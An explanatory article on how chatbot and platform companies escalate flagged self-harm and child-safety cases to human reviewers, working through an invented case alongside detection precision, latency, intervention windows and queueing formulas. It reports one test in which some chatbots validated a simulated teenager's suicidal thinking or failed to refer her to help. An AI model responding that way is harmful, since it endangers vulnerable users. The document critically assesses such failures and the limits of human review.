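# Escalation to human reviewers in practice: capacity, delay and rubber-stamping

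## What happens when a case is escalated to a human reviewer?

Escalation means passing a case from an automated system to a person who can decide what to do. Social media platforms and chatbot companies use it when their software detects signs that someone is abusing a child, or that a user may be about to harm themselves or somebody else. The software can scan far more messages than staff could read, but it makes many mistakes, and some responses, such as sending police to a house, do damage when the alarm is false. Companies therefore have a person review the case before they take the more drastic steps.

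Human review involves several steps, which the case below illustrates. The case and its clock times are invented, but the steps follow published accounts of real systems.

### One message, late at night

Dana, who is sixteen, has quarrelled with her mother and is typing to a general-purpose chatbot late on a Tuesday evening. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots in a mental health crisis, the most common reasons for doing so were ease of access, fear of judgment and fear of burdening another person. Respondents turned to chatbots even when they rated human help as available.

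At 11:10 p.m. Dana writes that everyone at home would be better off without her. The conversation moves to school and a film. At 11:40 she writes that she does not want to be here tomorrow.

Detection comes first. The chatbot has to recognise the danger to answer well, and separate monitoring software, often a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), scores the conversation for risk. Dana's earlier message is the harder one to detect. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguish explicit statements of suicidal thinking from implicit ones, such as feeling like a burden. They report that chatbots handle a single alarming prompt much better than warning signs spread across a long conversation.

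Products also respond differently to the same input. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes one run in which four chatbots received the same opening from a simulated suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in their first response. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions without referring her to help. Grok 4.3 gave crisis numbers and validated the suicidal thinking in the same reply. One run is weak evidence of how often each product fails, but it shows how much can go wrong before any reviewer is involved.

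If the software misses both of Dana's messages, no person learns of her case. Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, got two parent alerts from 450 test prompts on ChatGPT, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings.

Suppose the classifier misses the 11:10 message but flags the one at 11:40. A flag is an automated signal that a message, file or account may need attention. Three numbers determine how useful a flag is. In an invented example, a company handles a million conversations in a night, and the danger is real in 1,000 of them. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the harm is real, is therefore 0.1%. The software flags 900 of those 1,000, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 90%. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000 conversations, which adds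 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are real, so the precision, the share of flags that are real, is about 8%. Software that catches 90% of real cases can therefore still send reviewers about eleven false flags for every real one.

Dana's flag now enters the review queue, which consists of the flagged cases waiting for a human reviewer and the rule that orders them. The rule might put the oldest case first, or the one with the highest risk score. The queue's speed depends on the team's capacity, which is the number of cases it can review properly in a given time. Skimming gets a team through more cases but doesn't increase its capacity. Dana waits 32 minutes.

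At 12:12 a first reviewer opens the case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which a reviewer can dismiss the flag or mark it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or send the case up for closer review. A tired reviewer could mistake "I don't want to be here tomorrow" for a remark about skipping school. A wrong dismissal is hard to notice later because it looks the same in the records as a correct one. This reviewer is unsure and passes the case on, so it waits again, but for less time. At 12:29 a specialist reads the whole conversation, finds the 11:10 message, and decides six minutes later that Dana is in acute distress and that her mother should know.

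A text, an email and a phone alert go out at once, at 12:35, 55 minutes after the message that raised the flag. That is reasonably fast by current standards, since OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. But the mother's phone is on silent, and she doesn't read the text until 6:30, when she goes straight to Dana's room.

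Latency is the time from the first detectable sign of harm to an action that reaches the person at risk. In Dana's case it runs from 11:10 p.m. to 6:30 a.m., or seven hours and twenty minutes. The company's log shows 55 minutes, which is accurate but covers only the company's part of the delay. A company that publishes only that part tells the public little about the whole delay. Latency must be shorter than the intervention window, the time during which an action could still prevent or reduce the harm, but nobody in the story knows how long Dana's window is.

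If the mother had never answered, the only remaining stage would have been referral, which means sending a case to an outside body such as the police or a child-protection clearinghouse (an organisation that collects abuse reports from companies and passes them to investigators). This stage has barely existed for self-harm cases involving chatbots. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed such cases to the police or connected users directly to human support, rather than giving them contact details. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said the company was still working out when to contact emergency services if it detected a threat to life and could not reach a parent.

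A referral can also fail after it leaves the company. Responders need to know where to go, but CBS News reports that even counselors on the 988 Lifeline, the American suicide and crisis line, cannot see a caller's exact location. The line's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires crisis centers to confirm that the emergency services they request made contact with the person, and to have a plan for cases where they did not.

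These losses compound. If a case must pass through eight stages (detection, flag, queue, first review, specialist review, decision, action, outside responder) and each stage keeps nine real cases in ten, about 43 cases in a hundred get through, assuming the failures are independent. Real failures are surely not independent, since a blunt message tends to pass every stage and a veiled one may fail at several, so the figure only illustrates why the whole process shouldn't be judged by its best stage. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a similar picture from psychiatry, the Goldberg-Huxley model, in which people on the way from distress to treatment drop out at recognition, disclosure, referral and access.

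### The ladder of responses

Telling her mother was one of several things the company could have done for Dana. A ladder of responses orders the possible actions from least to most intrusive, and a company should go only as far up it as needed. For a chatbot, the usual steps are showing a helpline number, restricting an answer, sending the case to human review, telling a parent or chosen contact, and calling the police.

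A helpline number appears within seconds and barely inconveniences a user who was never in danger, but it offers limited help. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that a counselor and patient draw up together. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a provider personally connects the patient to the next source of care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

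Restricting an answer is just as quick. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. Blocking too much is risky, because a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave someone alone when they most need help.

Human review, the third step, is unusual because Dana receives nothing while it is happening. Meanwhile, a stranger reads what she thought she was typing to a machine, so she loses privacy before she gets any benefit.

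At the next level up, the alert goes to people Dana knows. OpenAI alerts parents only where parent and teenager have linked their accounts. *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta announced alerts for teenagers' self-harm chats with its own AI in July 2026. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a brief notice, without chat transcripts, to a person the user has picked in advance. How much these alerts help depends on who receives them. Dana's goes to the person she has just quarrelled with, and some respondents in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* had gone to a chatbot because a conflict with other people made them reluctant to seek human support.

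The highest level of escalation is to the police. Under the 988 policy, counselors may send emergency services without a person's consent only as a last resort, when the risk is imminent and collaboration has failed, or when an attempt is already under way. 988 Lifeline says fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services, and over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. The policy is cautious because these interventions can go badly, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and because the prospect of one frightens even people who are nowhere near being flagged. In a Pew Charitable Trusts survey cited by CBS News, around one in five adults worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement or a forced hospital stay. Each heavy-handed intervention may therefore discourage other people from speaking up.

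Companies put human review in the middle of the range of responses because false alarms do much more harm at the next step up. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the good an action does when it is real, and *C* the harm it does when it is not. Acting beats doing nothing when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. With the 8% precision worked out earlier, *B* has to be more than eleven times *C*. Offering a helpline number easily meets that condition, but a police visit often does not. If a reviewer reads the conversation and the probability rises to 60%, *B* only has to be more than two thirds of *C*. Reviewers are supposed to revise *p* mostly from context, since the same sentence can be a song lyric, a line of fiction or a plan. The inequality leaves out what may happen to Dana while the case waits for review.

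Escalation also assumes that the reviewer's reading adds information, which is doubtful. EDPS (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that operators will inevitably notice and deal with anomalies among the flawed assumptions about human oversight. Users also differ on whether they want a person. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six possible chatbot replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and 21.8% put immediate connection to a human first while 24.8% put it last. The survey's score for preferring resources or a handoff over further conversation was lowest among the people escalation is mainly for, at +0.07 for participants with two or more risk markers compared with +1.30 for those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year. The replies were hypothetical, and people may choose differently in a real crisis.

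### Review before, after and on appeal

Human reviewers read Dana's conversation before anyone told her mother. Reviewing a case before acting can stop a mistake, but it makes the person at risk wait. Services can reduce this problem by taking milder steps without waiting for the review. Under Trusted Contact, ChatGPT immediately tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. People review the case after that.

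Review after an action doesn't make the person wait, but it comes too late to protect them from a mistake. The 988 policy calls for review both before and after. Ideally, a supervisor approves a request for emergency services before the counselor makes it. A supervisory review follows, ideally within 72 hours, to assess whether something less invasive would have worked. The police have already left by then, so this second review benefits later callers.

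Review on appeal happens only if the affected person objects. British law relies on this kind of review. Inside Privacy quotes the data protection regulator's view that recent changes turned the rules on automated decisions into "a right of challenge with safeguards". Hogan Lovells, a law firm, explains that people must be able to make representations and have a human reviewer with authority and competence intervene. This suits someone whose account a company has wrongly banned, but it doesn't help Dana if the classifier misses her, because without a flag she has no decision to contest.

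### Four tests of a meaningful step

A process can include human review without the review changing anything. For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer must see the case in time, be able to judge it independently, have the authority to act, and have a helpful action available.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), the British data protection regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making, includes a version of the timing test. It says that human involvement must come before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it, and that occasional spot checks are not enough. The guidance is meant to protect people from unfair decisions, so its deadline is the moment the decision takes effect. When someone is in danger, the deadline is the last moment at which intervention can still help, and even a careful review has failed if it finishes after that.

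To judge a case independently, a reviewer needs to see enough of the conversation and have the time and attention to form a view. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have measured it in many settings. Rubber-stamping is approving a machine's output without an independent judgment that could have changed it. High agreement between reviewer and machine does not prove rubber-stamping, because the machine may be right, so the cases where the machine was wrong are more informative.

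An organisation can easily give reviewers formal authority and then undermine it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services sorted job seekers with a profiling algorithm that client advisers could formally override. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, heavy workloads, thin training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so. Someone reviewing a chatbot case who needs a manager's sign-off at one in the morning could be in much the same position.

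The last test, and the one that discussions of oversight most easily skip, is whether the reviewer can change the outcome. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this ability causal power and argue that an overseer needs it along with sufficient knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. They warn of "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. Suppose Dana had never linked her account to her mother's. The specialist could read her messages within a minute, understand them and have the authority to send an alert, but would have nobody to send it to.

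## How quickly do these harms unfold?

Dana's mother reached her seven hours and twenty minutes after the first warning sign. Whether that was soon enough depends on the intervention window. Researchers have estimated such windows for groups of people, usually by asking survivors afterwards, and their estimates range from under five minutes to several years. The studies cover different harms and also start timing from different moments.

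### From the decision to the attempt

In *Characteristics of impulsive suicide attempts and attempters*, Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001) studied 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had nearly died in a suicide attempt. Asked how long they had taken to go from decision to attempt, 24% said less than five minutes. Another 47% said an hour or less, according to *When?*, a summary from Means Matter, a Harvard suicide-prevention project. The remaining 29% took longer than an hour.

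In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said that ten minutes or less passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt, and 74.4% said that ten minutes or less passed between the decision and the attempt. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

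The two samples are too different for their results to be averaged. The people in the American study were young and had survived nearly lethal attempts, while the Innsbruck patients were 38 on average and two thirds had attempted suicide before. Still, in both studies at least seven in ten people acted within an hour of deciding. ScienceAlert, a science news site, reports on another study in which most intervals were either under five minutes or over three hours, so an average of, for example, ninety minutes would describe very few people.

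If a company's software first noticed danger at the moment of decision, action an hour later would come too late for 71% of the people in the American study. OpenAI's target for notifying parents is one hour. In *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*, Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025) conclude from this kind of evidence that a clinician would have to discover the decision within minutes, which they consider very challenging and often impossible. They also write that most people who go on to die by suicide have not yet decided when a clinician assesses their risk, so even a perfect interview could not uncover the decision.

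A chatbot is in a different position because the person may be typing to it during those minutes, but they may not reveal that they are in crisis. In Innsbruck, 63 of the 82 patients had some contact with another person between the first thought and the attempt, mostly by telephone and mostly with a partner, relative or friend. Only 16 said that they wanted to die, and 25 felt that they had given at least a hint. People may well tell a chatbot more than they tell a partner, but these figures suggest that not every crisis produces a clear message. Simon and colleagues also found that the under-five-minute attempts were less common among people who were depressed and more common among people who had been in a physical fight. Software that looks mainly for the language of depression could therefore be worst at detecting the crises that leave the least time to respond.

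All these figures depend on survivors' memories. Interviewing people within three days limits forgetting, but Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that survivors may play down or exaggerate what they did. The samples also exclude people who died and people whom a friend talked out of an attempt, so they miss the cases in which someone intervened in time. Official records of deaths offer a partial check. In one American data set cited by Means Matter, police or medical examiners' reports showed that a third of the young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis in the previous 24 hours. An argument with a family member, like Dana's, is the sort of crisis the summary describes.

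### Long risk before a short final phase

The last ten minutes usually follow a much longer period of risk. In *The forever decision*, Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 adults in the Netherlands who had attempted suicide in the past year. Their suicidal thoughts had begun at a median age of 15, and planning had started a median of six years before the recent attempt. The researchers conclude there is ample opportunity to intervene. Most participants felt that others had not taken their suicidality seriously enough. The participants had long histories, though, as 23 of the 27 had made more than one attempt and 25 were already receiving psychological care.

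Millner, Lee and Nock (2017), who developed the interview that the Dutch researchers based theirs on, found a much shorter timescale. About two thirds of the planning steps in their study took place within twelve hours of the attempt. The two findings are compatible if people form a rough plan early, do nothing further for years and then complete the remaining steps in a day.

In *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested that idea on patients who had not been selected for past attempts. They enrolled 2,744 patients at American military clinics and followed them for a year, but lost track of about a third. Fifty-two patients reported suicidal behavior, which here includes attempts that the patient or someone else stopped. Thirty of them said their suicidal thoughts or plans that year had begun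 on the same day as the behavior or later.

Of those thirty, 21 had experienced suicidal thoughts or behavior earlier in their lives, seven reported no earlier suicidal thoughts, and two had incomplete records. An earlier history was about as common among the patients whose risk had built up more slowly (17 of 22), so clinicians could not have used it to predict who would deteriorate within a day. A standard questionnaire at the start of the study had identified only 11 of the thirty.

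Chatbot companies can sometimes see the long phase when nobody else can. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, in conversations that run to nearly 1,800 pages, while her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how serious things were. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 line to her. Because the conversations went on for months, a reviewer with a two-day backlog would have had time to read them.

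The difficulty is choosing which conversations to read. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and NPR calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people. Months of warning give a company time to act, but the company still can't tell which week, or which ten minutes, will be dangerous.

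### Hour by hour

To avoid relying on memory, psychologists have sent people short surveys on their phones several times a day. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (2017), Kleiman, Turner and colleagues did this with 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings of suicidal thoughts differed by at least a standard deviation from the rating a few hours before. Hopelessness, loneliness and feeling like a burden also changed within hours. They tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were high, but were of limited use for predicting the next change.

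In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered surveys up to five times a day for 42 days. On some days they also answered one every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average.

With only the widely spaced surveys, the estimated duration of severe suicidal desire was 9.5 hours, but adding the ten-minute surveys reduced it to 1.4 hours. Someone who reports strong desire at noon and again at six may have felt much better in between, but with surveys hours apart, this looks like one long episode. The ten-minute surveys also picked up moments of high intent in six people that their ordinary surveys had missed.

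The researchers distinguished the desire to die from the intent to act on it. Current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours, but current intent helped predict later intent for only two or three. A reviewer who reads Dana's message three hours late can still infer something about her desire to die, but very little about her current intent. A calmer message at that point wouldn't prove she is safe, because intent can rise again just as quickly.

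Short episodes are also a reason for some optimism. If intent often subsides within a few hours, helping someone through those hours may be enough for that night. Deisenhammer and colleagues suggest that talking to a trusted person could help by distracting someone until the worst has passed. Phone surveys cannot show how often this works, because they measure thoughts and the people answering them may differ from those who go on to make an attempt.

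### Children

In financial sextortion, an offender, often posing as a girl, persuades a teenager to send a sexual image and then threatens to share it with friends and family unless the victim pays. Serious harm can follow the first message within one evening. Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, died by suicide in March 2022 less than six hours after he began messaging such an account. Two Nigerian brothers later pleaded guilty to sexually extorting teenagers and received long prison sentences in the United States.

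Two US federal agencies, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023 and linked at least 20 suicides to it. By 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports, knew of at least three dozen teenage boys who had died this way since 2021. Deaths are a small share of the reports, but most of the detailed timelines that reach the public come from these cases, so six hours is a poor guide to the ordinary case.

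Platforms can intervene at two stages. Before the teenager sends an image, an on-screen warning could prevent the extortion altogether, but this stage may last less than an hour. Once the offender has the image, the remaining task is to stop it spreading and keep the victim safe. A reviewer who opens the case the next morning can still ban the account and protect other teenagers, but may be too late to help the victim.

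Estimates of how long grooming takes vary even more, because researchers choose different end points. The WeProtect Global Alliance, an international child-protection body, used figures from a commercial monitoring firm in its *Global Threat Assessment 2023*. It reported that conversations on social gaming platforms reached a high-risk stage in 45 minutes on average, and in 19 seconds in the fastest case. Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2004) studied American police cases in which an adult met a child online and later committed a sex crime, usually in person. Most of the offenders had been in contact with the child for more than a month. Their data predate smartphones, but arranging a meeting still takes longer than sending a sexual message. A review that takes a day may well be quick enough to prevent the meeting, but it will often come too late to stop the first request for a picture.

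When an adult abuses a child live on video for a paying viewer, the broadcast may last only minutes and leave no recording for software to scan. But a 2020 study by International Justice Mission, a charity that works with police in the Philippines, found that victims there had been abused for two years on average. Payments can expose the pattern even when no one sees the video. Brown, Napier and Smith (2020), of the Australian Institute of Criminology, traced more than 2,700 transfers from 256 Australians to people whom Philippine police had arrested for arranging such abuse. Human analysts have a reasonable chance of acting in time on evidence that builds up over months, but almost no chance of interrupting a call they learn about while it is happening.

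### The Christchurch live stream

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. According to the company's own account, published within days, the stream lasted 17 minutes and fewer than 200 people watched it live. None of them reported it, and Facebook's automatic detection did not pick it up. The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the stream began, 12 minutes after it ended.

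Facebook said that it removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. The first user report came 29 minutes after the video went up, so the original was online for at least that long, and people viewed it about 4,000 times before it came down. Copies then spread far faster than the original. Facebook removed about 1.5 million of them in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of those at upload.

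A reviewer who opened that first report instantly would still have been too late to help anyone in the mosques. Removing the stream earlier would not have stopped the gunman either. Only the police could do that, and people at the first mosque were calling them within minutes of the first shots. Quick removal could have reduced the number of people who saw the killings, copied the video or took it as a model. Reviewers had more than 17 minutes to limit that harm, but their chance of doing so was shrinking quickly because each new copy made the next one harder to prevent.

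### Comparing latency with the window

The table sorts these harms by the time available. Most appear more than once, because their early stages leave more time than their late ones.

| Window | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Minutes | From a suicidal decision to an attempt, in many cases; the start of a sextortion or grooming chat; a single broadcast of abuse; an attack in progress |
| Hours to days | A period of raised suicidal intent; sextortion after the first threat; the spread of an attack video |
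| Weeks to months, or longer | Recurring suicidal thoughts; grooming that leads to a meeting; repeated live-streamed abuse; some planned violence, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, eight months after OpenAI flagged the attacker's account |

To know whether its reviewers are fast enough, a company has to compare the latency, *L*, with the length of the intervention window, *W*, both counted from the first detectable sign. Both vary from case to case, so the useful measure is *P*(*L* < *W*), the probability that the action reaches the person before the window closes.

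Take ten invented cases. In three of them the window is 5 minutes, in three it is 45 minutes, in two it is 6 hours and in two it is 3 weeks. Half of all cases get a response after 30 minutes and the other half after 3 hours, regardless of urgency. The three shortest cases always fail. The 45-minute cases succeed half the time, and the four longest always succeed. The probability is therefore

0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55.

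The service fails in 45% of cases, but it looks fast enough on average because mean latency is an hour and three quarters and the mean window is more than four days. The two three-week cases account for nearly all of that mean window, and their extra time doesn't help a person who has five minutes.

Speeding everything up may not help either. If the company halves both response times, to 15 and 90 minutes, the probability stays at 0.55, because the faster responses still miss the 5-minute cases and the slower ones still miss the 45-minute cases. If it instead keeps the original times but makes sure that all three 45-minute cases are among the five that get the 30-minute response, the probability rises to 0.70 without extra staff. To do that, the company would have to recognise the urgent cases before anyone had read them, which the phone surveys suggest is hard. Under either arrangement,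 reviewers would still be too late for the 5-minute cases, so any help would have to come before a reviewer sees them.

*P*(*L* < *W*) measures only whether help arrives in time. A helpline number that appears within a second scores close to 1 even if the user ignores it. A case that the software never flags has no latency to measure, so a company that leaves missed cases out of the calculation will overstate how often help arrives in time.

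## How many cases can a review team handle, and how long must they wait?

A review team's workload depends on how many flags the software raises, which depends partly on how common real danger is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. OpenAI says both numbers may change materially, because small differences in how it measures such rare events greatly affect the result.

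Suppose a detector catches 95% of the users who show the signs and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). If 1,500 out of a million users show the signs, it flags 1,425 of them and 9,985 of the other 998,500. About 12.5% of its flags are correct (its precision), with about seven false flags for every real one.

Even this example understates how many people would be wrongly flagged, because it applies the 99% to a person's whole week. If the detector instead wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent, someone who has twenty harmless conversations in a week has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

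### From flags to staff

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimate, so 0.15% came to 1.2 million people a week, as Platformer calculated. At ten minutes a case, reviewing one case per person would take 200,000 hours a week. If a full-time reviewer has 30 productive hours a week after breaks, training and handovers, the work would require about 6,700 reviewers.

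That number is for a perfect detector. The detector described above would raise 9.1 million flags a week, which would require about 50,700 reviewers. For comparison, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023, according to company figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024).

ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product lead. If the 0.15% rate still holds, 1.8 million people a week now show these signs. Reviewing the flagged cases would take 10,000 reviewers with a perfect detector and about 76,000 with the imperfect one.

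Ten minutes per case is an assumption. It is enough for one alarming message but far too little for Sophie Rottenberg's 1,800 pages. Even if the figure were halved or doubled, a company still couldn't have people read everything. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up.

### What a higher threshold saves and misses

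Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses how high a score must be to raise a flag. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but also misses more real cases. The table shows this trade-off for 800 million weekly users. It assumes that the scores of people at risk and of everyone else form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real scores.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Flags a week | Precision | Real cases missed | Reviewers needed |
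|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 9.13 million | 12.5% | 60,000 | 50,700 |
| 99.9% | 81% | 1.77 million | 55% | 228,000 | 9,800 |
| 99.99% | 60% | 0.80 million | 90% | 480,000 | 4,400 |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% reduces the number of reviewers needed by about 41,000, but the detector misses another 168,000 people a week, or roughly four for each reviewer no longer needed. Raising it again to 99.99% reduces the number by only another 5,400, and the detector misses a further 252,000 people a week, or about 47 for each reviewer. About a quarter of the flags removed in the second step are real cases, compared with about 2% in the first. A company that judged its detector by precision alone would still choose 99.99% (the bottom row).

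A higher threshold would probably miss more of the people who express themselves indirectly. Dana's message that everyone would be better off without her would score lower than a blunt statement of intent, so it would be dropped first.

A company can set different thresholds for different responses. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a classifier that flags possible suicidal thoughts and also fiction about suicide. When it raises a flag, a banner appears with ways to reach human support. A false alarm briefly irritates a novelist but takes up no reviewer's time, so Anthropic can tolerate many of them. OpenAI has a person review every Trusted Contact notification before it goes out, and says it tries to do this in under an hour. Each false flag there takes up reviewers' time and delays other cases.

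### Why waits grow before a team is full

Weekly totals show whether a team has enough hours, but not how long anyone waits. For that, consider a much smaller service that receives 60 flags an hour, each taking ten minutes to review. The arrival rate, λ, is 60 an hour. The service rate, μ, is the number of cases one reviewer can finish in an hour, here six. With *c* reviewers on duty, the utilisation is

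ρ = λ / (*c*μ),

which is the share of their time that reviewers spend on cases.

Ten reviewers could in principle finish exactly 60 cases an hour, but they would fall further and further behind. Flags arrive irregularly, and when reviewers sit idle for a few minutes they cannot save that time for the next busy spell. A team therefore needs some slack. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how much in the early twentieth century, while studying telephone exchanges. His Erlang C formula gives the probability *C* that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Writing *a* for λ/μ, the number of reviewers that the work would keep fully occupied,

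*C* = *X* / (*X* + *S*),

where *X* = *a*ᶜ / [*c*! (1 − ρ)] and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

The mean wait is *C* / (*c*μ − λ), which is the probability of having to wait divided by the team's spare capacity. With eleven reviewers and *a* = 10, *C* is 0.68 and the spare capacity is six cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.68/6 of an hour, or about seven minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Mean wait | People employed |
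|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 6.8 minutes | 62 |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 2.2 minutes | 68 |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 57 seconds | 73 |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 26 seconds | 79 |

The last column is larger than the first because a week has 168 hours and each person covers 30 of them, so every seat filled round the clock needs 5.6 people. Eleven seats need about 62. Adding 17 people cuts the mean wait from seven minutes to under half a minute, but it leaves reviewers idle for 29% of their time on duty, which a manager looking for savings could easily mistake for waste.

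The average wait of seven minutes includes some long ones. If the eleven reviewers take cases in order of arrival, about 3% of cases, or roughly 49 a day, wait more than half an hour. Dana's case, at 32 minutes, would be one of them. Extra staff can shorten the queue but not the review itself, which takes another ten minutes on average. Even the team of fourteen would therefore usually be too slow for someone who goes from decision to attempt in five minutes.

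Eleven reviewers would still finish about 99% of cases within an hour if flags kept arriving at 60 an hour. If the rate rises to 72, the team falls behind by six cases every hour because it can finish only 66. After eight hours, nearly fifty extra cases are waiting, and a new one takes about an hour to get a decision. If the rate then returns to 60, the backlog takes roughly another eight hours to clear, because the team can finish only six more cases an hour than arrive. Fourteen reviewers would handle the same surge with a mean wait of about two and a half minutes.

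*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern at Facebook, which used a simulator to test staffing changes before making them. In one simulated example, moving an additional queue to reviewers in Texas raised their work by only about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, but they had just 1,660 hours available. Utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from arrival to decision rose from about three minutes to 22. Because the results come from simulations and the paper disguises sensitive company data, the sharp rise in delay matters more than the exact minutes.

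Waits also depend on how many reviewers share a queue. A large team sharing one queue can run at high utilisation with short waits, since somebody is nearly always about to finish. But Makhijani and colleagues explain that Facebook splits its queues by features such as language, region and type of violation, and that a reviewer can take only the cases that match their skills. If the eleven reviewers each covered a different language and each received an eleventh of the flags, utilisation would still be 91%, but the mean wait would rise from seven minutes to 100. A company can therefore publish a short average wait while a teenager writing in a less common language waits far longer.

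Erlang's formula assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the team is large enough to keep up. Makhijani and colleagues say they built a simulator because Facebook could not count on either steady rates or adequate staffing. For a crisis service, the formula probably underestimates waits, because crises and staff shortages may well occur during the same hours of the night.

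### Severity-first queues

A team can also shorten the wait for urgent cases by reviewing them first. Suppose the software labels a tenth of the 60 hourly flags as urgent, and the eleven reviewers finish their current cases, then take any urgent case before the others. The mean wait for urgent cases falls from 6.8 minutes to about 41 seconds, while the mean for the rest rises only to 7.5 minutes. At this load, even an urgent case wrongly labelled routine waits, on average, less than a minute longer than it would without the rule.

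Such a mistake causes a much longer delay in an overload. At 72 flags an hour, cases labeled urgent still wait only about a minute, but the whole backlog builds up among the others. After eight hours, an urgent case with the wrong label waits most of an hour. If the queue ranks every case by its exact score, an urgent case with too low a score can wait even longer. Reviewers get through the top 66 each hour and don't reach the bottom six until the overload ends, so the ranking acts as a second, higher threshold that nobody chose. Until then, those six get no more review than cases the software never flagged, though the records may list them as "awaiting review".

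The same classifier often both flags cases and ranks them, which compounds its errors. A veiled message that scores just high enough to enter the queue will enter near the bottom. A second model, or a rule that looks at the whole conversation rather than the latest message, might catch some of these errors, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first model.

Facebook tested ways to stop cases from getting stuck. One was a priority score that rises with time. Makhijani and colleagues write it as

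*p*(*t*) = *p*(escalate) + α · commit(*t*),

where *p*(escalate) is a classifier's estimate that the case will need escalation and commit(*t*) grows the longer the case has waited. The company chooses α. A larger value means that fewer cases miss their deadline, but the ones that do need escalation wait longer, because reviewers spend more time on old, routine cases. If α is zero, the order depends entirely on the classifier.

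They also compared two ways of dividing reviewers' time among three groups of queues. Under strict ranking, reviewers worked down the groups in order. Under the alternative, they took 40% of their cases from the middle group and 60% from the top and bottom groups combined. Strict ranking prevented more harm for the same effort when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, the alternative did better because the bottom group contained many cases worth reviewing that strict ranking left until last.

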